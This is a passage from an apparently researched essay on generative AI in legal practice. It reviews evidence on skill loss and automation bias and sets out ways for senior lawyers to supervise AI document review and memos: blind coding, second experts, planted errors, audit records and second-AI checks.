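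How participants used the assistant also seemed to affect their quiz scores. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Participants chose their own approach, so the first group may just have been more interested in learning.

Trials in education have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Another, by Barcaui, compared chatbot users with people who studied in traditional ways. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a positive result from a trial in which undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay.

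| Trial | Participants | Results after losing access to AI | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | About 100 law students | No worse on questions, better on a memo | Same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | 0.27 standard deviations higher | Same session; most of the gain remained a week later |
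| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students | 17% lower if AI gave answers; no detectable loss if it gave hints | Later exam |
| Barcaui | 120 people | 11 percentage points lower | 45 days later |

To Fan, the outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Contractor and Reyes found that students who asked AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But no trial has randomly assigned people to think for themselves, so Fan's explanation remains a well-supported guess. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 competitive programmers. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for a group linked to elite competitions. That study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the difference.

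The evidence on trainee doctors is more encouraging. The seven less experienced doctors in Norway did no worse after losing the software than before they had it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though the study reviewed the past records of only six doctors. Polyp software marks a spot on the screen and leaves the examination to the doctor, whereas a language model can write the whole memo. A junior lawyer's situation is therefore closer to that of the programmers who handed their coding over to AI.

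### Skilled lawyers who don't know the documents

Another programming experiment comes close to testing the third loss. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game as a website. One group used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general advice and short snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered unannounced questions about their own code.

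Students who used the agent built more accurate websites in less time than those who did not, but understood them much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Students with stronger programming backgrounds understood more in both groups. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for background, so general skill did not make up for having the agent write the code. Agent users who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand least. The study tested almost only students' understanding of their own work from the previous hour, so it is weak evidence of whether they had become worse programmers.

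A lawyer whose software has reviewed the documents may be in a similar position. In Redgrave's study, the expert's random sample contained 73 of the collection's roughly 3,300 responsive documents, or about 2%. Someone who had read only those would have little chance of knowing the nicknames, habits and office politics that make an innocent-looking email important. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had never come across the name "air truck," so they couldn't search for it, and they couldn't have put it in a prompt either.

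But no single lawyer gained this knowledge from manual review. Verizon's 225 attorneys read an average of about 7,100 items each out of 1.6 million, and contract reviewers usually leave when a review ends. What they learned reached the trial team only if they flagged the right documents or someone asked them. In an unfiltered AI review, there may be no reviewers to ask. Lawyers can recover some of this knowledge by reading the production before trial, as they always have, but they won't learn what is in the discard set that way.

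### Able to check, but not checking

Lawyers can also keep the skill and the knowledge but fail to use them. A test taken without AI can't detect this problem, called automation bias, so it needs separate evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that took extra effort, or if they had a more favorable view of AI. Coding documents is much the same task, and a reviewer who must explain every disagreement with the software has a reason to agree with it.

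Boredom makes this worse. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor something effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. In Redgrave's study, about 1% of the documents that aiR rejected were responsive. A person checking those rejections at the managed team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour would come across an error about once every three hours.

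The legal evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores for defendants, found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first field trial, with a sample of 1,891, the scores made no detectable difference. These findings should ease the fear that lawyers will accept whatever a computer tells them, but a fluent memo with citations is harder to set aside than a number because it gives reasons to agree. Redgrave's expert, rightly or not, changed some of his decisions after reading aiR's reasons.

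The last step of the Minnesota trial may also show automation bias. When all the students revised a memo with AI, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer. But no students revised a memo without AI for comparison. Part of the pattern could also be chance, since memos that scored high partly through luck in the grading would tend to score lower the second time anyway.

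### Was document review good training?

Skeptics can reasonably doubt that junior lawyers lose much training when they stop reviewing documents. Contract lawyers with little prospect of becoming partners at the firm already did much of this work. Professional reviewers also missed many responsive documents, both at TREC and in the Mallinckrodt study, which suggests that repetition does not reliably build judgment.

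Cline's own account of learning supports the skeptics. She draws on research that attributes expertise to difficult practice with immediate feedback, such as a senior lawyer's markup of a junior's draft. Most first-pass reviewers get no such feedback, because nobody checks the great majority of their decisions. Her argument is therefore much stronger for drafting and research than for document review. A junior who codes 50 documents and then discusses every mistake with the lawyer running the case might learn more than one who codes 5,000 alone, although no one seems to have tested this.

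The belief that volume work builds judgment also relies on a biased sample. Today's partners did that work and became good lawyers, but so did many who disliked it and learned mainly from watching trials or arguing with colleagues. Nobody has compared lawyers who spent their first years on document review with similar lawyers who didn't.

Lawyers have given up manual work before. They once found cases through printed digests arranged by subject, and checked whether a case was still good law in printed volumes that listed later decisions. Databases replaced both, and few lawyers today could use the books quickly. Legal advice did not obviously get worse, but the databases only found cases and left lawyers to read them, whereas a language model can do both. The lack of obvious harm is also weak evidence in this field, since the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study saw nothing wrong with searches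 that had missed four-fifths of the relevant documents.

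## How can senior lawyers supervise work they do not do themselves?

Lawyers have always delegated work, and their conduct rules allow it as long as they supervise. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.1* covers the supervision of other lawyers, and its *Rule 5.3* (2022) covers the supervision of nonlawyers such as paralegals and outside contractors. States adopt their own versions of these model rules, including Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015).

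Under both rules, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. A direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person they supervise behaves properly. Neither rule requires the supervisor to repeat the work or specifies how much of it to check.

Supervisors are personally responsible for someone else's violation only if they ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to take reasonable action. A supervisor who never checks the work, and so never learns of a violation, can still breach the duty to make reasonable efforts.

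The Massachusetts comments on Rule 5.3 fit software fairly well, although the rule was written with people in mind. They include a document management company among the outside helpers a lawyer must supervise. They also say that supervision should account for nonlawyers' lack of legal training and the absence of any regulator who can discipline them, which is equally true of a language model. How much supervision an outside helper needs depends partly on the helper's education, experience and reputation. For a model, the nearest equivalent is its performance in tests on similar work.

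Regulators differ on how much AI output a lawyer must check. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, reading every contract may be unnecessary. A rule proposed by California's State Bar sounds stricter. Lawyers would have to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Taken literally, the rule would require them to check all 200,000 labels in a large document review, which would leave little reason to use the software. The wording may still change, since the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for comment until January 12,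 2027.

*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a proposed Florida Bar opinion that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. This makes sense for a deposition, because the witness hears each question before a supervisor could correct it. But deciding whether an email is responsive also takes judgment, so a ban on all work that calls for judgment could cover much of what courts already let software do.

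### Testing results or knowing the work

Experience with TAR suggests that lawyers can supervise by testing results, without understanding the software or repeating its work. Grossman and Cormack write that how the algorithms work should concern a practitioner no more than a drug's biochemistry concerns a patient. A judge can order a random sample without knowing what a support vector machine is. Such testing was an improvement on the earlier approach to manual review, in which courts mostly trusted the lawyer in charge, as Bauer (2018) explains.

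The objection is that every such test depends on someone who knows the work. In *How generative AI can enhance disclosure review processes*, the law firm Macfarlanes describes TAR as a way of applying the expertise of a senior lawyer who knows the case well. Generative AI needs that expertise too. Omrani and colleagues point out that senior attorneys have to put substantial effort into the review protocols that become prompts. Senior lawyers in 2040 who have never reviewed or drafted anything themselves could still calculate recall, but the figure may mean little. The evidence on whether lawyers will lose these skills is thin.

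Designing a test and coding the sample take different knowledge. The supervisor needs to understand sampling and, as Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) advises, have a working understanding of the tool and its limits. The person who codes the sample needs to know the law and the case. A firm needs only a few such people to test the results of a review, but it also needs a way to tell how good they are.

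### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

The simplest safeguard is for the expert to decide first, because an expert who has already read the AI's reasons for calling a document responsive may be influenced by them. The software hides the AI's label until the expert has coded the document and locked the answer. It then shows the label and the reasons, and logs any change the expert makes.

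Coding 1,000 documents takes 25 to 33 hours at the rate Redgrave's managed team achieved, which was 30 to 40 documents an hour. An expert who could see the AI's reasons would probably work faster. But Redgrave's expert changed 16 decisions after reading such reasons, and an answer key written with the AI's help can't measure the AI fairly.

A fully blind check of a research memo means redoing the research. For a quicker check, the supervisor can spend ten minutes before opening the memo listing the issues and authorities it should cover. In the earlier example of the car search, a supervisor who had written "would the police have found the drugs anyway?" would see at once that the memo never discussed it. Noticing the same gap while reading a fluent argument is harder. The method is plausible but unproven, and it works only for supervisors who know the subject well enough to write the list,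 because blinding removes the AI's influence but doesn't supply missing knowledge.

### A second expert

When an expert changes a decision after reading the AI's reasons, the AI may have corrected a mistake or talked the expert into one. The experiment that Cameron proposed after the Redgrave study could tell these apart. In practice it could work like this:

1. The first expert codes the sample blind.
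2. The first expert then reads the AI's reasons wherever the two disagree, including on documents that only the expert marked responsive.
3. A second expert codes every document on which the first changed a decision, mixed with others on which the first did not. Nothing shows which are which, or what anyone else decided.
4. The firm compares how often the second expert agrees with the first expert's final answer in each group.

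The unchanged documents provide a baseline, because competent lawyers disagree even without AI. Suppose the second expert rejects 20% of the first expert's unchanged decisions. If the second expert also rejects about 20% of the changed decisions, there is little sign that the AI misled the first. If the second expert rejects 60% of them, the AI probably persuaded the first to make many wrong changes.

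Redgrave could have done this with little work. aiR had missed only nine of the 73 documents that the expert considered responsive, so testing the other direction would have meant re-reading just those nine. A second expert could have read them, along with the documents behind the 16 changed decisions and 50 unchanged ones, in roughly two hours. A sample of 75 documents could reveal only a large effect, but repeating the test on several cases would provide better evidence.

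A second expert costs much more when the case is complicated, because the expert has to learn it first. A small firm may not have anyone suitable. Two lawyers who learned the case from the same briefing may also share its mistakes, and whoever runs the test would then take their agreement as proof that the AI was right.

### Planted errors

A supervisor who finds 14 errors in a batch of AI work can't tell whether those are most of them. Planting known errors in the batch and seeing what share the supervisor finds gives an estimate. Airport security does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

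Suppose a colleague plants 40 errors in a copy of the batch. They might include altered quotations, citations to overruled cases, and responsive documents labeled not responsive. The supervisor checks the copy in the usual way, without knowing which errors are planted. She catches 28 of the 40, or 70%, along with 14 real errors. If planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, those 14 are also about 70% of the real errors. The batch then had about 14/0.7, or 20, real errors, and about 6 remain.

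With only 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, which would leave between about 3 and 12 real errors. Luck in which real errors she happened to notice widens that range further. The assumption about difficulty matters at least as much:

| Share of real errors she catches | Real errors in the batch | Still there |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 16 | about 2 |
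| 70%, the same as for planted errors | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 28 | 14 |
| 35% | 40 | 26 |

The lower rows are more likely than the top one, because errors that are easy to catch are also easier to plant. Anyone can change a word in a quotation, but it takes a good lawyer to write a subtly wrong account of a case or remove an important issue without leaving an obvious gap. A firm can get more realistic errors by saving and reusing those it finds in its own work.

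Planted errors partly answer the objection that every test depends on an expert's labels, because whoever planted them already knows the answers. A firm can find out that a respected partner misses half of them without asking a more expert partner to judge. Planted errors also give a bored checker more to find. If 1,000 rejected documents contain ten responsive ones, adding 40 more raises the share from 1% to nearly 5%. However, finding errors more often may make the checker more alert than usual, and the test will then overstate how well she does in normal work.

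The colleague also needs to keep a list and remove all 40 afterward, including the 12 that the supervisor missed, because a planted case left in a brief is still a fabricated citation. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs to test language models. Firms could test their partners with similar material, but there seem to be no published results for supervising lawyers.

### Keeping seniors in practice and training juniors

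A senior lawyer could code 50 documents from a current case every week, which takes about an hour and a half. If the documents are a random sample of the whole collection, and the lawyer codes them before seeing the AI's labels, this also provides a running check on the review. After 20 weeks the lawyer will have read 1,000 documents from the case and may have come across a few nicknames that nobody thought to include in the prompt.

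Random documents give a lawyer little practice at recognizing responsive ones when richness is low. At 1% richness, the lawyer would see one responsive document every two weeks. It would help to add a second set of documents on which the AI and a reviewer disagreed, and to leave that set out of any estimate of recall. The evidence that regular practice preserves a skill comes mainly from studies of pilots, so how much practice lawyers need is a guess.

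Some lawyers still go back to the original documents. Allison Speigel, an Ontario litigator, told Canadian Lawyer that even when an AI summary is "totally correct," she ends up "wanting to go to the documents" because a few words can change a case (*AI is making the partner the new bottleneck in law firms*, 2026).

Junior lawyers need to do work that someone corrects. Paul Saunders, a partner at the Canadian firm Stewart McKelvey, told the magazine that he learned how contracts work by reading leases line by line, and that juniors can now skip this by uploading hundreds of leases and reading the summaries. He wants firms to bring juniors into client meetings and to pay senior lawyers for coaching, which firms tend to treat as unpaid extra work.

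Simulated cases could replace some of the reading juniors no longer do. A firm could have them code 50 documents from a closed case without AI, then go through every mistake with them the same day. Redgrave's lawyers used batches of this size from a closed case to correct their prompt, and the same batches would work for training juniors. The firm would have to prepare reliable answers, get the client's permission to reuse confidential files, and pay for the time itself, since no client will. Because someone has already decided what matters in a simulated case, it is better for learning to recognize a responsive document than for learning to advise an anxious client.

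### Specialists

The person responsible for the work can also rely on specialists. *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) calls a sound TAR process a team effort. Discovery lawyers know the legal standards, workflow managers run the process, technical staff handle the data, and review managers supervise the reviewers. Other lawyers don't have to master these jobs, but they must be able to explain the process to a judge or client.

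A specialist can spot that an elusion test sampled the wrong set of documents, which a trial lawyer might never notice. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, the special master, Maura Grossman, used the insurers' own figures to show how much was missing. But a special master is usually appointed after something has gone wrong. A discovery lawyer at the firm can step in earlier, though their employer's deadline and budget may make it harder to insist on another round of review.

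Specialists are also scarce. One person, Grossman, has served as a special master, advised producing parties and helped write much of the research that courts cite. Depending so heavily on a few people leaves the field vulnerable if they make mistakes or retire. Legal research and drafting don't yet have an equivalent profession that tests other lawyers' memos.

### Records that allow reconstruction

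On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging how companies control their use of AI, which federal agencies must now call "Super Intelligence" under an executive order. According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what instructions people gave, what they decided, what they warned about, and what the system then did. The guidance does not create new legal duties or require a particular way of keeping records. It concerns companies under investigation, but the same question is useful for a law firm.

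For a research tool, such records would include the lawyer's question, the searches the tool ran, the sources it opened, each draft, and the changes people made. A supervisor could then see within seconds if the tool had cited a case it never opened. Judging whether the tool understood a case would still require a lawyer who has read it. The records would also show whether an associate spent an hour on the memo or approved it in 40 seconds.

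Storing records is cheap, but it raises confidentiality problems. Some customers choose zero data retention, under which the AI provider does not keep prompts and answers. That reduces the risk of a leak, but if the firm keeps no copy either, nobody can reconstruct what happened. Robinson reports that prosecutors should ask whether choosing zero retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A law firm can store the records on its own systems and have the provider delete everything, though an opponent may later ask for the firm's records.

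A complete record doesn't make a bad review good, and it helps only if someone reads it. The Justice Department similarly warns in its memo that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't show by themselves that a company's controls work. The memo also gives companies a reason to look for misconduct, because timely detection can "strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively," even if the program failed to prevent the misconduct (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

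### The opponent as a check

In litigation, opposing counsel has reasons to look for fabricated citations and gaps in a production, and their client pays for the search. Knowing this also gives a lawyer a reason to check their own side's work first.

However, opponents look only for mistakes that hurt their own side, and they won't mention an argument that a brief should have made. In the car search, the prosecutor would certainly raise the rule that the memo left out, but only in court, after the client had relied on bad advice. *Schulte v. LinkedIn* showed that an opponent can also have a strong reason to look for mistakes but too little information to find them.

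In advice and contract work, there may be nobody looking for errors. The other party to a contract reads it closely, but has no reason to point out that an AI draft omits a limit on the client's liability. The client may discover the omission in a dispute five years later, or never. Meanwhile, the lawyer hears nothing and may conclude that the tool works well.

Before a sample of memos and contracts goes out, firms could have a lawyer who had no part in the work spend two hours on each document trying to show that it is wrong. The reviewer would get credit for every serious mistake they found. A colleague is a less forceful critic than opposing counsel because they may need the author's goodwill later. Someone from another office or from outside the firm would be freer to object. This review matters most for work that no court or opponent is likely to examine, but that is also where firms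 face the least outside pressure to pay for the review.

### Senior time

Most of these methods take up the same few senior lawyers' time. Erin Cowling, who runs a network of freelance lawyers in Toronto, told Canadian Lawyer that associates work faster with AI but "the partner still has to review it." A partner at another Canadian firm described a review that took one hour instead of six.

Suppose an associate spends six hours on each task and a partner spends one hour checking it. A partner with ten hours a week for checking can check ten tasks, or 60 hours of associates' work. If AI cuts the associates' time to one hour per task, 60 hours of their work produces 60 tasks, and checking them properly would take 60 hours. The partner can spend ten minutes on each, check one in six, or tell the firm to take on less work.

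A partner with ten hours to review sixty memos would do better to check fully those in which a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, plus a few chosen at random from the rest, than to spend ten minutes on each. Ten minutes each would give every memo a partner's approval, but it is the option most likely to turn checking into a formality. The random checks show whether the memos the partner assumed were low-risk really are. If that leaves too little time for the serious work, the firm has taken on more than it can supervise, however quickly its software drafts. Cowling's warning that clients won't pay for hours of work that AI does in two minutes makes this harder, since a firm that charges only for those two minutes has no money for the partner's time.

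### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI could check all 60 tasks, but how much that helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first AI makes 100 errors, and the second catches 80% of the errors it can notice. If it can notice all 100, 20 errors remain. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second catches 40 of the other 50, and 60 errors remain.

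Planted errors could hide this problem. If people write the planted errors, they won't reflect the models' shared misunderstanding, so the second AI might catch 80% of those too. The firm would divide the 40 real errors it caught by 0.8, conclude there had been 50, and believe only 10 were left.

Using a model from a different company may reduce the overlap, but two models can learn the same mistake from the same public sources. Giving the checker a different job is more dependable. A program that compares each quotation with the text of the court's opinion doesn't need to understand the law, so it won't repeat the first model's misreading, but it won't catch it either. According to Canadian Lawyer, the Law Society of Ontario's guidance is that a human must independently verify AI output, so a second AI there can add to a lawyer's check but can't replace it.

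A second AI is probably most useful for deciding what the senior lawyer should read. Suppose a firm wants to know which of 5,000 leases allow subletting. Two different tools answer the question for every lease and disagree on 300. A lawyer reads those 300, then a random 300 of the 4,700 on which the tools agree, without seeing the tools' answers. If the tools were right about all 300 in the random sample, the firm can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the agreed answers, or 47 leases, are wrong. The lawyer reads 600 leases instead of 5,000, and the random sample would probably expose any mistake that both tools make often.
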